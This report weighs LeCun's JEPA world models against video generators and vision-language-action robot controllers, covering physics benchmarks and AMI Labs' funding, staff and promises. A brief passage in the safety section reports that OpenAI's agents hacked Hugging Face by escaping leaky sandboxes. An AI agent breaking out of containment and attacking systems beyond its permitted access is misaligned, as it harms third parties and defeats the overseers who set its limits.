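No approach leads in every area. Generative world models, which produce video or 3D scenes, make the most convincing pictures but are poor at predicting what will happen in them. JEPAs did very well on an early test of physical common sense, but only slightly better than guessing on a harder one. Most general-purpose robot controllers are built from language models that can read images. LeCun's criticism of video generation has held up better than his claim that JEPA is the alternative.

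### The camera panning round a room

LeCun illustrates his argument against predicting pixels with a camera that pans round a room. He told Lex Fridman in 2024 that a system shown part of the room can guess that the rest will contain walls and furniture, but it can't predict the painting on the wall or the texture of the couch.

As with the robot planners, a model that makes a single prediction gives an average of the possible outcomes, which for a picture of a room is a blur. Listing a probability for every possible picture is also impractical. For a frame of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possible pictures has over 26 million digits.

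Modern video generators can predict video without averaging the possible outcomes. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until one plausible frame is left. If the frame includes a painting, the model produces a particular one rather than the average of all paintings. This leaves LeCun's objections that most of the effort goes into details that don't matter and that a plausible frame may not be the right one.

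Google DeepMind's original Genie learned a set of possible actions from unlabelled internet videos and used them to generate playable 2D games, as Wang and colleagues describe. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates environments that a user can explore in real time and that stay consistent for a few minutes. World Labs, a startup founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, makes a model called Marble, which produces lasting 3D worlds that users can export and edit, according to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*.

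A newer model comes close to LeCun's example. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a system that takes in photographs, each tagged with the camera's position, and generates up to a minute of high-resolution video showing what a camera would see from somewhere else. Atlas produces its outputs one after another, as a language model does with tokens, but makes each picture by removing noise. In one demonstration, it turned a single ground-level photograph of a garden into an aerial view in which the garden was accurate but the rest of the property was made up. With a second photograph, the cottage next to the garden was also correct, and with a third, so was the main house.

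So LeCun was right that a model can't predict the part of the room it hasn't seen. Atlas just fills the gap with something believable. That is fine for a film or a game, but an invented door could mislead a robot looking for the exit. (The robot could generate several versions and check whether they agree, at some cost in time.)

World Labs' own tests of Atlas measure appearance and geometry. Human raters judged that Atlas followed a camera path better than five rival video models in 75% to 94% of comparisons, although the rivals received the path only as a written description. Its average error in 3D reconstruction was about 12% lower than that of the best specialised open-source model. Neither test involves predicting what would happen if someone pushed an object. The chip maker AMD is paying $8.2 billion for World Labs, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’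 Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). The deal is good evidence of commercial interest in generative world models, but very little evidence of how well they model physics.

### Does a good video mean a good prediction?

In August 2026 LeCun responded to progress in video generation by saying that generating video is not the same as modelling dynamics for control. Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Li writes that world models learn "the statistical structure of space and time", while LeCun wants something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Atlas, which users control mainly by moving a camera, fits Li's definition much better than LeCun's.

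But LeCun also makes a testable claim. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one picture, for example, a box sits a few millimetres short of the point where it would fall off a table, and in the other the box is just past that point. Eleven video models continued each picture. Two vision-language models then classified each video's outcome, whether or not the video looked realistic. A video model solved a pair only if both videos ended correctly, so random guessing would solve 25% of pairs.

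The best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3%. On the simulated scenes, no model solved more than 5.3%. The eleven models included two versions of Cosmos 3, which Nvidia developed for robots and other physical uses.

Scores can fall below chance in two ways. A model that shows the box falling in both videos gets the pair wrong every time. Luo and colleagues also counted a video as wrong if the judges disagreed or couldn't tell what had happened. If that applied to a fifth of the videos, random guessing would solve only 16% of pairs.

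A second experiment mostly avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues moved the object in equal steps, only one of which crossed the tipping point. The video models changed the outcome about as often on the harmless steps as on the decisive one. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answered in words from the same pictures, changed its answer on 61% of the decisive steps and 15% of the harmless ones. A coding agent that measured distances in the picture came close to finding the exact tipping point. Reading the picture accurately was the hard part, since only 4 of 761 predictions changed when the researchers fed the agent's measurements into a physics engine.

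The video models had more trouble predicting the correct outcome than drawing it. When the prompt stated the outcome, the best model solved 73.7% of pairs. This strongly supports LeCun's reply. But the systems that did better write their answers as text, which fits poorly with his views on language models.

Video generators may simply reproduce what usually happens in their training videos. *Trimming the Long-Tail of Visual World Modeling Evaluation* (2026) tested several, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and found that they performed worse as scenes went from ordinary to unusual to impossible. The models often produced familiar patterns instead of following the instruction.

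Luo and colleagues tested no JEPAs and no robots, so their results can't show which approach is better for control. Researchers could find out by giving a JEPA and a video generator the same robot, the same recordings and the same time to choose each movement, then counting the tasks each finishes. The closest existing comparison is probably between V-JEPA 2's planner and a much slower one that generated pixels, but it mostly shows that generating video of every possible future takes time.

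Latent-dynamics models may offer a compromise. DreamerV3, for example, learns by reconstructing images but practises on its own predictions of a compact state. According to Wang and colleagues, it trained stably in more than 150 environments without manual tuning, and an earlier version of Dreamer has learned on a real robot. So training a model to reproduce pixels doesn't stop it from being useful for control. Having to generate pixels when choosing an action seems to be the bigger handicap.

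Another handicap is that a video doesn't list the objects in it or their positions. In Wang and colleagues' survey, only 6 of the 163 papers that built a system included a way for other programs to query the state of an object or a physical quantity. A robot has to determine whether the cup is in its gripper, and a picture of a gripper near a cup may not be enough. JEPAs have the same problem, since nobody can read a cup's position directly from an embedding.

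### Surprise at impossible events

The best evidence for JEPAs comes from a method that psychologists use with infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Researchers show a JEPA pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and measure its prediction error on the frames that follow instead of looking time. The model gets a pair right if its error is larger for the impossible video.

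Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, tested V-JEPA on pairs of videos in which one was physically impossible (*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, 2025). Without training on any of the tests, the model got 98% of pairs right on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing gives 50% on all three. VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels, scored only marginally better than untrained networks. So did two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL-7B, which the researchers tested by asking which video was impossible.

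On IntPhys's private test set, V-JEPA also matched or beat people recruited online. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance. These results fit LeCun's view that predicting embeddings teaches a model about objects without anyone building the knowledge in. V-JEPA was weaker on events that depend on how objects interact. It showed no significant gain over untrained networks on collisions in GRASP, or on solidity in GRASP and InfLevel.

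The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Garrido and colleagues varied how much video each model saw before predicting, and used the length that worked best for each physical property. *Time-JEPA* (2026) used one setting for everything and reports that the original V-JEPA scored 50.7% on GRASP, which is no better than guessing and well below the 66% in the earlier test. The two runs may also have differed in other ways.

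IntPhys had become too easy, so *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,416 realistic computer-generated videos. Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls along a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes direction or carries straight on. Carrying straight on is normal without the obstacle and impossible with it, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of motion looks odd. Objects also disappear from view for a while, sometimes because the camera turns away.

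Three people rated each video, and the human score is their majority verdict. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Embeddings | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Embeddings | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
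| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o | Text | Not tested | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| People | | Not given | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2 came first among the models on both sets, but its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash on the held-out set was 0.3 percentage points, or about one video in 344. Both scored about 40 points below people on the main set, and Gemini beat V-JEPA 2 by 64% to 54% on the easiest part of it. Results on the older IntPhys test are also less favourable to JEPA than the 2025 study suggested, because Cosmos, an early generative model from Nvidia, scored 85%.

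A bigger problem is that prediction error doesn't reliably measure surprise at broken physics. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 on computer-generated clips of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each case, the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, even when there was a platform to stop it. When the researchers used a single error threshold to identify impossible clips, it wrongly flagged about 69% of the normal ones.

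This looks a lot like what Luo and colleagues found in video generators. A small change to the scene reverses the right answer, but the model's response stays much the same. V-JEPA 2 avoids predicting pixels but still has this problem, perhaps because a sudden stop is harder for it to predict than a smooth fall, whatever is under the ball.

Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested whether a model's prediction error rises at the place and time where the physics goes wrong. For a small V-JEPA partway through training on video from cameras worn by young children, the whole video and the relevant patch gave different answers for 43 of 150 pairs. Another small model, also trained on children's video, had its score on one kind of event fall from about 80% to 54% when only the relevant patches counted. A much larger V-JEPA's score on the same events rose from about 68% to 73%.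 The larger models' successes therefore don't seem purely accidental, but a high score on whole videos isn't enough to show that a model's error rose in response to the violation.

### Physics inside the video generators

Video generators may contain more physical knowledge than their videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three generators in reverse, adding noise to real and impossible clips along the path each generator would normally follow to remove it. They recorded the network's internal state at each stage and trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from those states whether a clip was physically possible.

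Averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, the probe was right 81% of the time for the best generator, a small version of Wan, and 71% of the time for one version of V-JEPA 2. All three generators beat both tested versions of V-JEPA 2 on this average. The probe did no better than chance (50%) on the compressed video that went into the generators, so the generators' networks must have computed the information it used.

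That counts against LeCun's claim that a model has to predict embeddings to learn this kind of thing. It falls short of a reversal, because a probe learns from labelled examples and shows only that the information is there. In Hristov and colleagues' probe on IntPhys 2, V-JEPA 2 did better, reaching 58% while VideoMAE2, a pixel predictor, stayed at chance. Esmati and colleagues' results still fit well with those of Luo and colleagues, because a generator could contain the relevant information and fail to use it when it produces the next frame.

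### What can multimodal language models see?

There seems to be no published IntPhys 2 score for the leading multimodal language models of late 2026. This is a serious gap, because the models in the table are well over a year old. *WorldBench* (2026) also tested models of the same generation as those in the table, using questions about physics in video. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.7% correctly, only slightly better than chance.

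Newer models do much better on at least some tasks. *PhySimCode* (2026) tests whether a model can write a program that reproduces a physical event shown in a video. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 all far outperformed the ten older models in the main study, and Claude Fable 5.1 seemed to understand the physics best. But this extra comparison used only ten hand-picked examples. Writing a simulation also suits language models unusually well, because they can use equations they learned from text.

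Visual perception is a clearer weakness of language models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested people and models on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture, which require looking at it repeatedly and keeping track. People got 96.1% right, GPT-5.5 got 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%, despite its strong reasoning and coding. These tasks don't involve physics, but a model that loses track of what it is looking at will have trouble predicting what happens next.

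*RoboJudge* (2026) found that frontier multimodal models agreed poorly with people when they judged whether videos of robots were physically correct. A nine-billion-parameter model trained specifically for the job agreed best. If special training on physical judgements helps a small model that much, some of the weakness probably comes from the training data and not from predicting tokens. (It is also a reason for some caution about Luo and colleagues' use of multimodal models as judges, although those judges only had to say what happened in a video, which is easier than deciding whether it was realistic.)

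Language models can now solve some physical problems from a picture, often by treating them as geometry or code. LeCun's broader criticism that they lack a reliable understanding of images still seems right.

### What robots run on

The models behind chatbots can pick up a coffee mug after some extra training, although chatbots themselves can't, as ABC News says in summing up a point made by Martin Hebert, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. A vision-language-action model starts as a language model that can read images and then learns to output movements as well. These models have driven much of the recent progress in robotics, according to *Vision-Predictor-Action* (Lee, 2026).

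In the simplest versions, the model writes movements as tokens. If each movement is seven numbers and the model plans 16 movements at once, it has to write at least 112 tokens one after another. That is slow for a model with billions of parameters. Google's RT-2 could update a robot's movements only one to five times a second, depending on the size of the model, which makes it hard for the robot to catch a slipping cup.

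LeCun has long said that tokens suit continuous signals poorly, and he seems to have been right about movement. Newer controllers such as π0 use flow matching, which turns random noise into a whole series of movements in a few steps, and methods of this kind can run at 30 to 100 updates a second. But π0 still uses a pretrained vision-language model to process the scene and the instruction, so it departs from the language-model approach only in how it generates movement, where LeCun's criticism fits best.

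Lee replaced the language model's decoder with a small JEPA predictor. One network picks a skill such as grasping, the JEPA predicts the embedding that should follow, and a flow-matching network produces the movements. The controller has under 20 million trainable parameters and makes each decision in 10 to 14 milliseconds on a laptop chip.

Lee's JEPA-based controller succeeded in 40% of 200 trials on LIBERO-10, a set of long simulated tasks, but in only 10.5% when it had one camera instead of two. Lee acknowledges that earlier controllers have done better. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model from 2024, managed about 54% on the same tasks, but it is hundreds of times larger and had seen far more robot data, so this isn't a fair test of the two designs. Lee's result is better evidence that a JEPA can make a robot controller fast than that it can make one good.

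Video generators are also a good starting point for robot controllers. Nvidia researchers reported in January 2026 that Cosmos Policy, a Cosmos video model further trained to output movements, succeeded in an average of 98.5% of trials across the LIBERO benchmark's four sets of tasks. LIBERO is a simulation, and with scores this close to 100%, it is no longer useful for comparing good controllers. Even so, the result counts against the view that generating video is a distraction from control. What Cosmos models learn from video evidently helps a robot, even though they may be bad at predicting whether a box will fall off a table.

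Several groups have added joint-embedding prediction to existing kinds of robot controller. Lee describes three examples:

- VLA-JEPA adds a JEPA that predicts how the scene will change, but keeps a vision-language model with about two billion parameters.
- JEPA-VLA takes embeddings from a frozen video JEPA and feeds them into existing vision-language-action models as an extra source of visual information.
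- ACT-JEPA uses the prediction of embeddings as an additional training task for a controller that imitates demonstrations. It doesn't need a large language model.

In VLA-JEPA and JEPA-VLA, the JEPA improves how the system represents motion, while the language model still interprets the instruction. JEPAs may well come into ordinary use this way. That would vindicate LeCun's view that robots need to predict in embedding space, but not his forecast that language models would lose their central place.

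### A cat, a ten-year-old and a learner driver

In July 2026 LeCun proposed judging AI against a house cat's understanding of the physical world, the chores a ten-year-old can do, and a teenager's ability to learn to drive in hours.

The driving comparison measures how fast a system learns. Waymo's driverless cars already carry paying passengers in several American cities, so current AI can drive, but they needed vastly more driving data than a teenager does. LeCun is right that this is a huge difference, though the comparison somewhat favours the teenager, who has already spent about 17 years learning how objects move and how people behave. A fairer comparison would take a model pretrained on ordinary video and count only the hours of driving it then needed. V-JEPA 2 used this approach to control a robot arm, but moving a cup with help from people is much simpler than driving in traffic.

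Nobody has developed a proper test of whether a machine has caught up with a cat in modelling the physical world, and it isn't obvious how to decide this when their strengths are so different. A cat can judge a jump onto a narrow shelf it has never seen before, and no result described here shows a robot with comparable judgement. But some robots can do at least parts of jobs that cats can't, such as loading a dishwasher.

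Household chores are the most useful test because anyone can see whether they have been done. In 2025 the startup Physical Intelligence showed π0.5, a vision-language-action model, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. It put dishes in the sink and made beds, with frequent mistakes. A ten-year-old is far more capable, and can do an unfamiliar chore after a single explanation and notice if a glass is about to fall. Still, the π0.5 results make it hard to maintain that a robot built on a language model will never clear a table. The better question now is how reliably such a robot can work unsupervised in an unfamiliar home, and demonstrations chosen by its maker are a poor way to find out.

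## What has AMI Labs, the startup founded on the idea, done so far?

AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion and hired several of the researchers who worked on JEPAs at Meta. By early December 2026, a year after its creation, it doesn't seem to have released a product or published a benchmark result in which one of its systems beats a language model. That isn't unusual for a company that starts with basic research, but AMI has little time left to help LeCun's forecasts come true.

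### Why LeCun left Meta

LeCun led AI research at Meta for 12 years (Global Finance, *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup*). In that job he oversaw the development of Llama, Meta's family of language models (SiliconANGLE, *Yann LeCun’s new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models*, 2026). Smith (2025) reported in *The rise of Yann LeCun, the 65-year-old NYU professor* on 11 November 2025 that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave within months to start a company. He announced the plan publicly later that month.

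In his announcement, LeCun wrote that he wanted to continue his research programme on "advanced machine intelligence", and that many of its uses lay outside Meta's business. That would have been a good reason to leave even if Meta was right about language models, but he also thought it was wrong. Oreskovic (2026) described him in Fortune as convinced that Meta was betting on the wrong technology. That summer, Meta had set up a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang, a much younger executive, and LeCun had begun reporting to him.

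Meta's managers had seen JEPA's results from the inside and still put most of their money into language models. This is weak evidence against LeCun's view, because a company that needs products to sell next year may pass over a good idea that needs ten more years of work.

### A billion dollars for a dozen people

Smith (2025) reported in Fortune on 19 December 2025 that LeCun was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, before the startup had launched. *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), from Bloomberg Government, reports that AMI announced the completed round on 10 March 2026, when it was less than three months old. The valuation was still $3.5 billion. Investors were presumably paying for the people and the idea, since they had little else to judge.

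The $3.5 billion valuation excludes the new money. Including it, the company was worth about $4.5 billion on paper, and the new investors owned roughly 23%. Oreskovic called the deal Europe's largest seed round ever, second worldwide only to the $2 billion that the American startup Thinking Machines Lab raised in June 2025.

Five firms led the round, including Jeff Bezos's investment office. AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) also names Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota Ventures and the Dassault family's industrial group, among many others. Some of these could become customers or supply data from their factories, but AMI describes them only as investors and backers. Meta isn't on the list, although LeCun said when he left that it would be a partner.

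The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran Nabla, a French startup whose software writes up doctors' consultations. LeCun chairs the board and is still a professor at New York University. According to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*, AMI launched with about a dozen employees across Paris, New York, Montreal and Singapore.

Serena's *AMI Labs* lists Saining Xie as the chief science officer. He is best known for co-inventing the diffusion transformer, a design behind many of today's image and video generators. His role at AMI is a little surprising, because the company's chairman thinks generating pixels is a waste of effort. AMI also hired Michael Rabbat and Pascale Fung, who had both worked on JEPAs at Meta, and Quentin Garrido, who had tested V-JEPA on videos of impossible events.

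Xie's background matters for judging the company later. AMI has publicly committed to world models, but it could still build a generative one if JEPAs disappoint, and the success of that model wouldn't count as a success for JEPA.

### What AMI promised

In its launch statement, AMI Labs said it was building systems that "understand the world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan". LeCun had told his Davos audience that language models could not do these four things. AMI also wants its systems to be "controllable and safe" and to have a world model at their centre. The statement contains no deadline or measure of success for these goals.

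AMI Labs' entry in a French technology directory, Numeum's *AMI*, lists its markets as industry, robotics and healthcare. It does not mention writing, programming or office work, which are what most people use language models for. AMI could therefore do very well as a business without taking many users from ChatGPT or Claude.

Nabla is the first partner AMI has named. In healthcare, a world model might take a patient's current condition and a proposed treatment, and predict the patient's condition a week later. A doctor could then compare several treatments before choosing one. The main difficulty is that doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a model trained on hospital records could learn that strong drugs make people ill. Hospitals can't avoid this problem by trying treatments at random, as a robot can with movements.

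LeBrun warned in March 2026, the month he raised a billion dollars from investors, that AMI could take years to get from theory to commercial use. He told TechCrunch that the company was starting with fundamental research, unlike a typical AI startup, which might release a product in three months and have revenue in six. His timeline is hard to reconcile with his chairman's forecasts, because if the first commercial uses are years away, the end of language models must be even further off.

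### Is safety a selling point?

LeCun has argued for AMI partly on safety grounds. In his April lecture, he said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of their actions, and that "it might be dangerous" to let them act anyway, according to Brown University (2026). A system that checks the predicted consequences before it acts ought to be safer.

He sounded less worried about the agents themselves in October. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about a series of incidents, the best known of which happened in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blamed "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain agents, and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He called the incidents "totally preventable".

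These two positions are compatible, since an agent can lack foresight and also be badly contained. But if a better sandbox would have prevented the incidents, they are a weak reason to adopt a new kind of AI. Foresight also doesn't make a system safe by default. A planner carries out whichever actions best meet its objective, so if the objective leaves out some kind of damage, the planner won't act to avoid it. To avoid damage, the planner also has to predict it correctly, which is hard for models that can fail when the background changes colour.

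### What has come out so far?

It's hard to say how much research to credit to AMI. LeCun co-wrote many of the JEPA papers published in 2026, but he also works at New York University, and his most frequent co-author, Randall Balestriero, is a professor at Brown. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) attributes the two late-May preprints, on LeJEPA's theory and on how brittle current planners are, to LeCun's "circle". Meta released V-JEPA 2 before AMI existed. These papers are all evidence about JEPA, but we can learn very little from them about what AMI has done with its money.

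AMI's staff have mostly appeared in public as speakers. Michael Rabbat gave an invited talk at a workshop on world models at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference (Rabbat, 2026, *Invited Talk # 5 Michael Rabbat (AMI Labs)*).

The most interesting statement came from Garrido on 14 October. Speaking in Seoul, he proposed that factory robots should combine a world model with a vision-language-action model, which can decide on movements quickly. He also presented a study in which a robot succeeded at 70% of its tasks, as 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reported. (A success rate like this can't be compared with other results unless the tasks are the same.)

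Garrido's proposal makes good engineering sense. A robot built this way could choose among sensible movements instead of random ones, as the LeWAM planner does. If each of the controller's suggestions had an independent 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of three would work, so a world model good enough to recognise a working suggestion could nearly double the success rate. A poor world model would add delay and might pick the wrong suggestion.

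The proposal also shows that AMI's researchers are far from replacing language models in practice, because a vision-language-action model is built on one. LeCun could reasonably call the world model the central component if it made the final choice of movement, but not if the language model used it only to evaluate risky movements.

LeCun was also in Seoul that week, looking for help with data. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that LeCun thought Korea could contribute its manufacturing strength and AI researchers. The event also featured Project Tapestry, which uses federated learning. In this method, each organisation trains a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's weights, so the data never leaves the organisation.

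Getting data could be one of AMI's biggest problems. Language model developers began with text that anyone could download, but the sensor records of a shipyard or a car plant belong to the company that runs it. The internet has plenty of video, but it rarely comes with a record of the actions that caused the events it shows, and a planner needs both. AMI therefore needs industrial partners much earlier than OpenAI or Anthropic did.

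Apart from Nabla, AMI doesn't seem to have announced a customer or partner that uses its models. There is also no sign of revenue or a second funding round. In October, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) still described AMI as a company building world models for industry.

### What the funding proves

The funding is good evidence that experienced investors thought AMI was worth the risk, but they didn't need to believe LeCun's forecast to think so. Suppose an investor expects AMI to be worth $100 billion if its technology works and nothing if it doesn't. If the whole company is priced at $4.5 billion, the investment breaks even at a 4.5% chance of success. The real figure would be higher, because later funding rounds would shrink the investor's share and the money would be tied up for years, but someone who thought AMI had a 90% chance of failing could still be keen to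 invest.

Many of AMI Labs' backers have also invested in companies that build language models. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells chips to nearly all AI developers, so it will do well if world models succeed and at least as well if language models keep growing.

Investors can also make money without the technology replacing language models. AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 13 November, paying with about 15 million of its own shares, according to 권 (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*. World Labs' shareholders got a valuable stake in a chip maker even though language models remained dominant. AMI's investors might hope for a similar outcome.

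Before 2026, LeCun could offer the excuse that nobody had put serious money into his ideas outside a company with other priorities. He no longer can, because AMI has now received that kind of funding.

### Is a billion dollars enough?

AMI has little money by the standards of the leading language-model companies. OpenAI's reported revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of AMI's entire seed round in four and a half days. To make the round last 55 months, until the October 2030 deadline for LeCun's Seoul forecast, AMI could spend about $19 million a month.

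The comparison exaggerates AMI's disadvantage, because OpenAI's costs include running its models for hundreds of millions of people, and AMI has no such users. JEPA research has also been cheap so far, since models such as LeWorldModel are small. If LeCun is right that predicting embeddings is a more efficient way to learn, AMI should need much less money than its rivals to get the same results.

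The gap is a good reason for AMI not to have a general assistant that competes with Claude or ChatGPT. But if AMI fails to show within two or three years that a JEPA can control a robot better than a vision-language-action model trained on the same data, the gap would be a poor reason, because university groups have run smaller experiments of this kind on a fraction of AMI's budget.

Nine months after the seed round, it is too early to treat AMI's lack of results as a bad sign. OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and became very successful, though it took four and a half years to release its first commercial product, paid access to GPT-3, in June 2020. On the same schedule, AMI's first product would arrive in the middle of 2030, only a few months before JEPAs are predicted to be mainstream.

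### What AMI would have to show, and when

LeCun's deadlines require results well in advance, because developers need time to test a new method, rebuild their products around it and persuade people to switch. If that took two years, which would be quick, AMI's milestones would look roughly like this:

- *Now, for the March 2028 forecast.* AMI would already need a system that was clearly better at the work today's assistants do, and it isn't aiming at that work.
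- *By the end of 2027, to make the later forecasts plausible.* AMI would need to publish a robot result that outsiders can reproduce. The robot should work in an unfamiliar building from a spoken or typed request, choose the intermediate steps itself, and beat a vision-language-action model that had the same training data. Current JEPA planners fall short on every part of this.
- *By late 2028, for the October 2030 forecast.* One world model would have to handle several very different jobs, such as a robot arm and a chemical plant, without a separate predictor for each. It would also have to help with tasks that people now give to language models, or developers of general assistants would have no reason to adopt it.
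- *By January 2030, for the forecast of a better paradigm.* AMI would need to beat the best language models of that time at reasoning and planning, in a test that it didn't design.

The robot result is the most important one to follow, since it is within AMI's budget and close to what its researchers already know how to do. Success would be strong evidence that JEPA is a better basis for controlling machines, but much weaker evidence that language models will be replaced, because a customer could buy AMI's robot controller and keep using a chatbot for everything else.
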